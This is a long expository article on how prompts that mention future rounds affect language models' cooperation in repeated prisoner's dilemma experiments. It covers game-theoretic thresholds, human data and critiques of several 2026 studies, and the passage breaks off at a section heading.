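# Telling a language model that a game will continue: effects on cooperation and their limits

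## Why the expected length of a game matters for cooperation

Large language models increasingly act as agents that negotiate or share work with other agents, often with the same partner more than once. Researchers study whether models cooperate in such dealings by using repeated games from economics, in which players make the same simple decision several times and can react to what happened before. What a model does in these games often depends on the information its prompt contains about the future. The prompt may include a statement that more rounds will follow, the probability of another round, or a reminder that the best move in a single round may not produce the best total. This kind of wording, called long-horizon framing, directs the model to later rounds or to the total score without changing the payoffs.

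There is good reason to expect that telling a model a game will continue has some effect on cooperation, because whether a player gains from cooperating can depend on its horizon, meaning the number of further rounds it expects. A short calculation shows how long that horizon must be.

### A single round

The game in most of these experiments is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, at the same moment and without seeing the other's choice. Their points depend on both choices:

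| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 each | player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists label these payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) and *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) both use these values, and the second paper traces them to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

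Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner is likely to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p + 1 for defecting and 3p for cooperating. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than cooperating, because 5 and 0 average 2.5.

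### A known last round

Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so that round is a single prisoner's dilemma and both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change it, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, then to round seven, and so on back to the first. Each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have brought. This argument is called backward induction, and it also works for a hundred rounds.

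As Pal and colleagues point out, defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about the partner. The argument for defecting in each earlier round also assumes that the partner will follow the same reasoning. A partner who plays grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) note in *Facing the Grim Truth* that the best plan against a known grim player in a game of known length is to cooperate until the last round and defect only there. Over ten rounds, that plan earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while the backward-induction strategy of defecting from the start earns 5 + 9 = 14.

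Even selfish players can keep cooperating for a while when they are unsure what type of player their partner is. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) traces this result to a 1982 paper by David Kreps and three co-authors. So early cooperation in a ten-round game doesn't show that a player reasoned badly. Cooperation in round ten is harder to justify, at least for a player who only wants points, because it gives up one or two points and gains nothing in return.

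### A fixed chance of another round

In other games, a random draw after each round decides whether another follows. The probability that one does is called the continuation probability, δ. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). This is ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and four at δ = 0.75. Players can't use backward induction because it starts from a known last round, and they never know that a round is the last. The expected number of rounds still to come also stays the same however long the game has already run.

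Whether cooperation pays then depends on how the partner answers a defection. Grim trigger gives the harshest answer. A player who cooperates with it throughout expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets T now and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

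δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With these payoffs, a player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if at least one more round is expected on average. The same comparison holds for defecting later, because the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same throughout the game. Duffy and colleagues derive the threshold in the same way for people who play against a computer, and their payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15 also happen to give 0.5. The derivation assumes that players care only about their own expected points.

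Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Someone who defects against it in every round earns exactly what a permanent defector earns against grim trigger, so δ must again be at least 0.5. But tit-for-tat leaves room for another kind of cheating. A player can defect once, accept S in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds the cheat expects T + δS, where a cooperator expects R + δR. To make the cheating unprofitable as well,

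δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

A milder punishment deters defection only if players expect the game to last longer. At δ = 0.6, for example, a selfish player has enough reason to cooperate against grim trigger but not against tit-for-tat.

The next table gives the expected points from three plans against tit-for-tat. The figures for constant cooperation and constant defection are the same against grim trigger.

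| δ | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

When the chance of another round is 0.9, steady cooperation earns more than twice as much as steady defection. At 0.75, cooperation still earns the most, but only about half a point more than alternating between defection and cooperation. At 0.25, the game will probably end before the other player can punish a defection, so steady defection and alternating both earn more than cooperation.

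### Why a long future does not settle the matter

A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A long future rewards cooperation only when the partner's later moves depend on one's own. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply at any δ is to defect. Two players who always defect are therefore in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Defection is also the best reply to a partner who always cooperates. At δ = 0.9, it earns 50 points against such a partner, while cooperation earns 30.

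Four strategies with this property recur in the experiments:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects permanently.
- Win-stay lose-shift cooperates first, and later cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round.
- Forgiver cooperates first, and later defects only if it cooperated in the previous round and the partner defected.

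Pal and colleagues classify models' behaviour by comparing it with such strategies. Other researchers program the strategies as opponents, so that every model faces the same behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the first three among its thirteen fixed opponents. Jung and colleagues program their opponents to be either generous, sustaining mutual cooperation, or extortionate, taking more than an even share of the gains.

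The best reply differs even among these four strategies. A player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift or Forgiver alternates between earning 5 and 1. This averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, and earlier points are worth more if there is any chance that the game will end. At δ = 0.9, the defector expects 31.1 points and the cooperator 30. Pal and colleagues note that Forgiver stops being an equilibrium as soon as the stopping probability rises above zero. No fixed value of δ therefore makes cooperation the correct move against every partner who retaliates.

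Players usually do not know which strategy their partner is using. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) adopts a simplification from earlier work, in which the partner plays either grim trigger or constant defection. A player then does better with grim trigger only if the partner is likely enough to play it too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum probability is one in 17 at δ = 0.9, one in five at 0.75 and one in two at 0.6. Below 0.5, defection does better even against a partner certain to play grim trigger. Above that threshold, a longer expected game lowers the trust a player needs to cooperate first, which may be why cooperation can keep rising with δ.

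### An unknown length

Some prompts give no length, or mention only "several rounds", so the player has to guess. A player who thinks another round is likely enough is in much the same position as one who knows that δ is high, and cooperating with a partner who retaliates can be sensible. There is less reason to cooperate if the player suspects that the game is about to end. Because the correct choice depends on these beliefs, there is no single correct answer to compare the player's behaviour with unless the beliefs are known.

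The expected length of a game also affects how researchers should score models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, ran prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs that always lasted 15 rounds. Their prompts gave the current round number but didn't mention when the game would end. The first version of the paper compared the models' play with the backward-induction answer, which is to defect in every round. The corrected version withdrew that benchmark because it applies to games whose players know which round is last. The models had cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of valid choices, averaged over blocks of rounds, right up to round 15. Those rates are far from the old benchmark, but under the corrected reading they fit conditional cooperation by players who expect the game to continue. Such players cooperate with partners who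 cooperate and stop cooperating with those who don't.

### What people do

Human players respond to the continuation probability, but they have to learn to. Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a random ending. T, P and S were 50, 25 and 12 points, and R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session. First-round cooperation over all the games came out as follows:

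| Points for mutual cooperation | Threshold for δ | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

In the one setting where δ was below the threshold, cooperation fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to about 5 per cent after more than a hundred rounds of practice. With 40 points for mutual cooperation and δ = 0.5, δ was above the threshold and cooperation was an equilibrium, but only 19 per cent of first moves were cooperative. Players in that setting had to be at least 72 per cent sure that their partner was playing grim trigger for cooperation to be the better choice, which may help explain the low rate.

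A higher δ did not increase cooperation at the start. In their first game with 40 points at stake, 54 per cent of students cooperated at δ = 0.5 and 37 per cent at 0.75, the reverse of the later pattern. The later pattern holds across the wider literature. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. An uncertain ending also matters, apart from the game's length. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated more in games with a random ending than in games of fixed length, even when the expected number of rounds was the same.

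When people know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down late in the game. Embrey and colleagues had students play up to thirty games of known length in a row. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a modest temptation to defect, 88 per cent of first moves in the later games were cooperative, compared with 3 per cent of last moves. Players gradually settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on, and the most common breaking point moved about one round earlier for every ten games. Backward induction describes the direction of this shift, but it is a poor description of how practised players open a game.

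### How a language model plays

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure for having a language model play a repeated game. A program turns the payoff table into a few sentences of rules, adds a record of the rounds so far, and asks for a move. The model answers with a single letter. The program puts the same game to the other player, works out the points, adds the new round to the record and sends everything again. Ten rounds therefore take ten separate prompts for each model, and nothing carries over between prompts except what the program copies into the text. The two moves usually have neutral labels, F and J in this study and L and R in the one by Pal and colleagues, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not influence the model's choice.

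Studies differ in how they present the game to the model. In 30-round games, Jung and colleagues put the rules and the model's role in a standing instruction and supply the history with each new request. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits the visible history, the past rounds that the model can see when it chooses, to the last two or the last forty.

A model learns about both the past and the future of a game from text, and the text need not match what happens. Liu and colleagues told their models that another round would follow with a probability of 99 per cent, but every game stopped after 200 rounds, a limit the prompts didn't mention. In much of the work by Pal and colleagues, there was no next round. They described one possible outcome of a previous round, asked for the model's move, repeated the question fifty times, and did the same for the other possible outcomes to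 infer the model's strategy. Yet the prompt described an interaction "over several rounds" and a final reward equal to the total points. A student in a laboratory plays the rounds, learns from them how long games tend to last, and takes home money, whereas a model in these experiments relies on the prompt and whatever assumptions about such games it acquired in training.

How much a model works out from those sentences depends partly on its type. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow instructions and, in these studies, have no training in reasoning at length before they answer. Jung and colleagues test two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-3-12B-it. They also test three reasoning models, which are trained to write out extended reasoning first: Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. All five are small models whose weights anyone can download. Other studies separate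 the two types less clearly. Liu and colleagues ask every model for a rationale before its move in their main games, while Pal and colleagues forbid any explanation in the answer but run GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high. Written reasoning gives a model room to calculate, and it might compare payoffs over one round or over many. The one-round comparison, 4p + 1 against 3p, always favours defection, but the comparison over many rounds can favour cooperation, provided that the model takes into account the future described in the prompt.

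## The different ways a prompt can point to the future

Researchers' prompts to language models refer to later rounds in five ways. They state the number of rounds, give the chance of another round, announce that the current round is the last, make the total score the goal, or remind the model that the best move now may not give the best total. The first four can change which move is best because they add a fact about the game or a new goal, but the reminder can't, because a player who knows the rules could already have worked it out.

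Published prompts contain examples of each. The instructions in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) set the length of a prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies how messages between agents affect their choices, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares small models with human players. The other two examples come from Liu and colleagues and Jung and colleagues.

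| Wording | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | "a total of 100 rounds" (*Nicer Than Humans*) | The facts of the game |
| Chance of another round | "there is a 70% chance the game continues" (Tirapongprasert and colleagues) | The facts of the game |
| Last-round announcement | The interaction ends after the current round (paraphrased from Liu and colleagues) | The facts of the game |
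| Goal | "maximize your total points over all rounds" (Gao and Raffo) | The goal |
| Reminder | The best single-round strategy "may not necessarily lead to the highest total score" (Jung and colleagues) | Only what the model attends to |

### What a rational player should do

Stating the number of rounds can strengthen or weaken the case for cooperation, depending on what the player expected. The number shows how much future cooperation a player could lose by defecting now, but it also sets a last round from which backward induction can start. For a rational player, meaning one that cares only about its own expected points, learning that there will be 100 rounds is a reason to cooperate with a partner who may reciprocate if it had expected only one. A player that had expected the game to continue indefinitely would instead have less reason to cooperate late in the game.

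It also matters whether the partner has been told when the game will end. Jung and colleagues use programmed opponents that choose each move after the first based on the outcome of the previous round, so the approaching end doesn't affect them. Another language model given the same number might start to defect early.

A stated chance of another round lets a player calculate whether cooperation is worthwhile. Tirapongprasert and colleagues use the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a chance of another round of δ = 0.7. This is well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation against grim trigger, but just above the two-thirds needed against tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 10 expected points, while alternating between defection and cooperation earns 9.8. These figures don't account for the experiment's random errors, which reverse one chosen action in ten.

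The player also has to believe the stated chance of continuing. All of these games ran for 30 rounds, but at δ = 0.7 only about one game in 31,000 would get that far, so a careful player would have reason to doubt the stated chance long before the end. The 99 per cent in the prompts of Liu and colleagues fits their 200-round games better, since about one game in seven would last that long.

When a prompt announces the last round, the decision becomes a single prisoner's dilemma, in which a rational player defects. Cooperating can't protect later rewards, so a model that still cooperates may be doing so for another reason, such as fairness, or it may not have applied the information.

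If a player's goal is the current round's score, it should defect even if a thousand rounds will follow. If the goal is the total score, the best move depends on the horizon, which Gao and Raffo describe only as "many rounds", although their games lasted 100. In their game the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, so against grim trigger or tit-for-tat, cooperating scores at least as well as defecting if the player puts the chance of another round at one in three or more. "Many rounds" probably implies at least that chance. Gao and Raffo also ask the model to choose its action "for this round ONLY" in order to maximise the total. The phrase presumably limits the answer to one move, but a model could also take it as limiting the goal to that round's score.

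Jung and colleagues' reminder adds no new fact or goal. Their standard prompt already gives the exact number of rounds and asks the model to maximise its total score, and the payoff table supplies the other information it needs. A player already using all this information should therefore play the same way with the reminder as without it. If a model's play changes, it may have been neglecting the later rounds, or it may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

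### Short-term, long-term and silent prompts

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied prompts with no information about how long the game will last. One of their two games is a Cournot game, a form of quantity competition. Each agent chooses a quantity x and earns x(b − X), where b is the value of a unit to that agent and X is the sum of all the quantities.

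An example shows why this resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two agents and b is 12 for both. If each chooses a quantity of 3, each earns 18. One of them could raise its quantity to 4.5 and earn 20.25, leaving the other with 13.5. If both keep adjusting like this, they end up at 4 and earn only 16 each. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

The agents were copies of Google's Gemini Pro running in separate sessions. Yao and colleagues illustrate their myopic, or short-sighted, prompt with the second game, in which the agents bid for shares of a resource. In this prompt, the researchers told the agents to maximise net utility "for THIS round only" and not to consider future rounds. The agents gave the best reply to each other's moves, and play settled at the Nash equilibrium.

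The multi-round prompt, illustrated with the Cournot game, described a repeated game of T rounds and asked agents to maximise cumulative utility. Agents with this prompt recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their actions very slowly and explored little. Their final actions depended on their random opening moves.

When the prompt did not give the number of rounds, the agents behaved as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play. Their behavior was unstable and varied a great deal between models. Yao and colleagues describe this only in general terms, so the size of the instability is unclear. The result is still plausible, because an agent that has to guess how long the game will last may guess differently each time.

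The contrast between the myopic and multi-round prompts is harder to interpret. The prompts set different goals, and one forbids any thought of the future, although Yao and colleagues describe them as differing mainly in the number of rounds. Standard theory also doesn't predict a large difference from the number of rounds alone. If everyone knows T and all the payoffs, backward induction leads to the single-round equilibrium in every round, as in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the agents did not know each other's payoffs, which leaves more room for other behaviour.

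Stating the number of rounds also seems to have made the agents aware of the game's end. Yao and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning and moves to build a formula in which the weight an agent puts on the others' payoffs shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds remaining.

### A benchmark for the wrong game

Cooperation can stay stable when a prompt doesn't say how long the game will last. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's 15-round games, whose prompts left out the length, average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 throughout. The first version of the paper described the game incorrectly and so compared those rates with the backward-induction answer.

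That version described a game of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds. Backward induction still works in such a game, because everyone knows that a fifteenth round would be the last, and it predicts that players will never cooperate. Models that cooperated nine times out of ten therefore seemed to depart almost completely from rational play, and their cooperation at the end looked especially odd.

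Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked their first release against the raw transcripts and corrected its description of the game the models had played. The length was fixed, but the prompts gave no upper limit. To a model, round fifteen was no different from round five, and there was no known last round from which to reason backwards.

The same rates are therefore no longer evidence of a mistake, because a model that expected the game to continue had as much reason to cooperate in the last round as in any other. The lack of a late drop also does not show whether the models can use backward induction. To test that, researchers would have to tell the models the number of rounds and see whether cooperation falls near the end, as it does among experienced human players.

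The corrected reading doesn't show that the models reasoned well either. If its partner rarely defects, a model that always cooperates would have much the same cooperation rate as one that carefully adjusts to its partner's behavior. The players could also exchange promises, which may have raised cooperation for reasons unrelated to the horizon.

The analysis still reflects the old assumption in one place. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fit each model's choices with a formula that gives future payoffs less weight once fewer than ten rounds remain, although the models could not know when that point had come. The correction does warn that the formula rests on design choices and that its results do not measure a model's underlying rationality.

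### Why bundled wordings are hard to interpret

Many prompts combine several of these wordings. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) has an early example, which gives a goal and a number of rounds in one sentence: "Your goal is to maximize your total payoff over 5 rounds." If a model cooperated more with this sentence in the prompt than without it, researchers could not tell whether it had responded to the goal or to the number.

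Liu and colleagues compare their last-round announcement with a continuing prompt that combines a 99 per cent chance of another round, a statement that actions will be visible in future rounds, and the goal of maximising long-run points. They acknowledge that the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

A rational player in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to cooperate only if another round follows, the partner will see today's move and can respond to it, and the player's goal extends beyond the current round's score. Because all three conditions are needed, adding up their separate effects would not show their combined effect. Testing the conditions separately would take eight prompts, one for each combination of a final or continuing game, visible or hidden actions, and a short-run or long-run goal.

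A model that responds to the incentives should cooperate more only when the game continues, actions are visible and the goal is long-run. If it also cooperates more when the prompt gives a long-run goal in an announced last round, the phrase itself is probably affecting its choice. This design would still have a weakness, because a model that can see past rounds in the prompt may assume that its partner will see the current one, even if the prompt doesn't say so.

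Yao and colleagues report cooperation from a prompt that combined even more elements. For the bidding game, it specified ten rounds and a cumulative goal, explained how lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised agents to open low, match low bids and punish high ones. With the values in that prompt, two agents at the Nash equilibrium each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, but they would earn 0.9 each if both bid 0.1. The agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. But the prompt had given them most of a cooperative strategy, so their success is weak evidence that a long horizon alone leads models to cooperate.

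A bundle does less harm when it stays the same throughout an experiment. Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the 70 per cent chance next to a request to consider the model's "long-run interest", but they compare games with and without messages, and both parts appear in each. Their results can therefore show what messages do, but not how much of the cooperation in either condition is due to the stated chance.

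*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) comes closer to isolating one fact. Its standard prompt always includes the payoffs and the goal of maximising the total score, while the stated chance that the game ends after each round is 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament. The games ended with those probabilities, up to a limit of 30 rounds, so the stated chance was accurate, but models in different tournaments also built up different records of play. More successful strategies became more common after each phase, which changed the mix of opponents. The cleanest comparison is between first moves in the opening phase, before these differences could develop.

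Even when only one sentence of a prompt changes, a model may be reacting to the new words and not to what they mean. In a separate bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a reframed prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 0.08 to about 0.66, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. An experiment that tests the effect of mentioning later rounds therefore needs a control sentence of similar length and tone that has nothing to do with the future. If cooperation rises just as much with the control sentence, the mention of later rounds did not cause the increase.

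## The experiment with a one-sentence reminder

Jung and colleagues tested whether a one-sentence reminder about the total score changes how a model treats generous and extortionate partners. The test is part of SODE (Social Dynamics Evaluation), a set of prisoner's dilemma experiments with five small open models. In the main experiment, each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programmed opponents. The researchers then added the reminder for two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tried it in small groups of agents.

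### Four programmed opponents

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, designed the four opponents for an experiment with 60 people. Each is a program that looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability:

| Previous round | Strong extortion | Mild extortion | Mild generosity | Strong generosity |
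|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperated | 0.692 | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.182 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.538 | 0.786 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.364 |

The generous programs start by cooperating, always cooperate after the other player cooperates, and sometimes cooperate after a defection. The extortionate programs start by defecting and never cooperate after the other player defects. After the other player cooperates, the strong extortioner cooperates only 54 to 69 per cent of the time. All four programs still reward cooperation, since each is much more likely to cooperate after the other player cooperates than after a defection.

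The exact probabilities come from the theory of zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. Such a strategy fixes a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. With the strong extortioner, the program's average payoff above 1 point a round is three times the other player's, so the other player can raise its own score only by raising the program's score three times as much.

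### Two measures of reciprocity

The main measure in SODE is regime discrimination (Δreg), the model's cooperation rate against the two generous programs minus its rate against the two extortionate ones. A model that cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and 30 per cent with the extortionate ones scores +0.6. A model that always cooperates or always defects scores zero, and a negative score means the model cooperates more with the extortionate programs.

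The other measure is how much cooperation drops after a betrayal. Jung and colleagues take the model's cooperation rate after rounds where both players cooperated and subtract its rate after rounds where it cooperated and the opponent defected. Tit-for-tat scores +1, because it always cooperates in the first case and never in the second.

Without the reminder, the five models scored as follows:

| Model | Type | Δreg | Drop after betrayal |
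|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| gemma-3-12B-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The reasoning models differed from one another more than the two types of model did on average. Olmo hardly distinguished between the opponents, while Qwen cooperated far more with the generous ones. Llama cooperated slightly more with the extortioners, and its negative drop means it was more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' behaviour "passive compliance" and say it leaves them open to exploitation. Against the extortioners, the reasoning models' games mostly ended up near mutual defection, with each player earning about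 one point a round.

### A calculation that stops after one round

Qwen's written reasoning suggested why it defected. In round 3 of a game, it calculated an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, where p is the chance that the opponent would cooperate. Defecting pays more for every p, so the model defected. In round 14 of a game, it estimated from the history that p was about 0.5, compared 1.5 points for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and defected again.

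The arithmetic is correct for one round, but it wrongly treats p as a fixed property of the opponent, when all four programs base their next move on what the model does now. Suppose the opponent is the strongly generous program and p is 0.5. If the model cooperates, the program will certainly cooperate in the next round. If the model defects, the program will cooperate with a probability of 0.182 or 0.364, depending on its own last move, for an average of 0.273. If the model cooperates in the next round either way, it expects 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 points over the two rounds by cooperating now, and 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 by defecting now. Looking one round further ahead therefore makes cooperation the better choice. The same is true against the strong extortioner, though the difference is smaller, at 3.3 points against 3.0.

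Predicting the opponent more accurately would not have helped Qwen, because 4p + 1 exceeds 3p for any p. Kang (2026) generalizes this point in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Under Kang's assumptions, agents that predict only the next move and choose the best reply to it eventually settle near an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Cooperation that depends on later rewards requires an agent to compare whole plans for the rest of the game.

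It is less clear how much of the models' behaviour this calculation explains. Jung and colleagues print two excerpts, both from Qwen, and describe the calculation as frequent without counting how often it occurred. The calculation also fits poorly with another part of SODE, in which the models played single rounds against strangers. The one-round calculation is correct there and always favours defection, yet the reasoning models cooperated in 60 per cent of trials that gave no information about the stranger, compared with 20 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. Those rates are rough because the trial set contained only ten such cases.

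The other 1,000 trials included a score for how cooperative the stranger had been. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Telling the models that their choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. The reasoning models evidently responded to a stranger's past conduct even when doing so earned them nothing in that round.

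A model can also defect because it has misjudged its partner. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek model in SODE, with the same payoffs and again for 30 rounds. They told the model that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round and asked which action would best serve its "long-run interest". They then cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely the model was at that point to choose each move and which type of opponent it thought it faced.

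Against tit-for-tat, where cooperation was the best move, the model's probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 before it began reasoning to 0.35 after it finished. Against four other fixed opponents, reasoning made the best move more likely, but that move was usually to defect. In almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds, the model misidentified its opponent by the end of its reasoning, and in 95 per cent of those rounds it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning. As mutual defections accumulated in the record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

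This model's reasoning led it to defect even though its prompt mentioned the long run. Once both sides keep defecting, a player who is retaliating looks the same as one who never cooperates. A reminder about the total score might correct a calculation that stops after one round, but it doesn't help the model tell those two opponents apart.

### The added sentence and its effect

Jung and colleagues reminded the model that the strategy with the best "immediate payoff in a single round" might not produce "the highest total score over the entire game". The reminder doesn't mention cooperation, the partner or the number of rounds. But defecting always has the higher immediate payoff, so the reminder is specifically an argument against defecting.

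The standard prompt already included everything a player needs to look ahead: the number of rounds, the goal of maximising the total and the fact that the co-player would stay the same. The model did have to work out the current round number by counting past moves, whereas *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* states both the current round and the number of rounds in its prompts, as in "This is round 1 of 10". But a player needs the current round number mainly to notice the end of the game, so having to count moves can't explain why a model would neglect the future in round 3.

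With the reminder, Qwen's Δreg rose from +0.53 to +0.80. Its drop after betrayal hardly changed (+0.93 to +0.91). Llama's Δreg went from −0.12 to −0.10 and its drop after betrayal from −0.28 to −0.18, so it still did not favour the generous opponents.

With the reminder, Qwen cooperated more often and more steadily with generous opponents. Against extortioners, cooperation collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. If Qwen's cooperation rate with extortioners was about the same in both conditions, its rate with generous opponents must have risen by about 27 percentage points, or about eight more rounds in a game of 30.

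The drop after betrayal helps narrow down what changed. A drop of +0.93 is possible only if Qwen cooperated after at least 93 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds and after at most 7 per cent of betrayals. Qwen was therefore already good at continuing cooperation, and quick to stop when the partner defected, before it saw the reminder. The reminder may have led it to open with cooperation more often, to return to cooperation after a spell of defection, or to lapse less often. Even a 7 per cent chance of lapsing in each round would end a run of mutual cooperation after about 14 rounds on average, and recovery is hard for a player like Qwen. A generous program usually defects in the round after a lapse. If Qwen cooperates in that round, it is betrayed and almost always defects in the next one, even though the program was certain to cooperate.

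### Comparing the same model with itself

The summary table in SODE makes the effect look larger than it was. For the reasoning models, it sets an average over three models without the reminder against the result for Qwen alone with it. For the instruction-tuned models, it compares an average over two with Llama alone. The full results in the appendix allow a comparison of each model with itself:

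| Measure | Summary table, without → with reminder | Same model, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: Δreg | +0.29 → +0.80 | +0.53 → +0.80 (Qwen) |
| Reasoning: drop after betrayal | +0.49 → +0.91 | +0.93 → +0.91 (Qwen) |
| Instruction-tuned: Δreg | −0.03 → −0.10 | −0.12 → −0.10 (Llama) |
| Instruction-tuned: drop after betrayal | −0.07 → −0.18 | −0.28 → −0.18 (Llama) |

Comparing Qwen with its own baseline removes nearly half of the apparent rise in Δreg and all of the apparent near-doubling of the drop after betrayal. Both of Llama's scores moved slightly towards zero, although the summary suggests that the reminder made its results slightly worse. The main text of the paper is inconsistent because it compares Qwen with its own baseline but Llama with the two-model average.

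Jung and colleagues also write in their introduction that the reminder increases conditional cooperation in "several reasoning models", but they report results with the reminder for only one. Results for DeepSeek and Olmo would have been informative, because those models had more room to improve. In their conclusion, they describe the reminder as saying that current actions influence future reputations, but it doesn't mention reputation. A sentence that did would have given the model a new reason to cooperate.

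The evidence for a difference between model types therefore comes from only one model of each type, and the two also had different instructions for their answers. Qwen could write up to 60 lines of reasoning before its move, while Llama had to give a reason of under 100 words and nothing else. Llama's lack of response might come from its training or from having little space to use the reminder.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for Δreg, but a rough bound on the standard error is possible if the framed games were as numerous as the others. Each cooperation rate is then an average over 100 games, and because each game's rate must lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average can't be much above 0.05. Qwen's change combines four such averages, so its standard error is at most about 0.10. The rise of 0.27 is 2.7 times that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Llama's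 change of 0.02 is well within the range of chance.

The missing control is a bigger problem. The researchers tested only one wording of the reminder and didn't test a neutral sentence of the same length, so they can't tell whether Qwen responded to the idea of a total score, to the implied warning against defecting, or to any extra instruction. Testing several paraphrases would show how much the effect depends on the exact wording.

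### The reminder in groups

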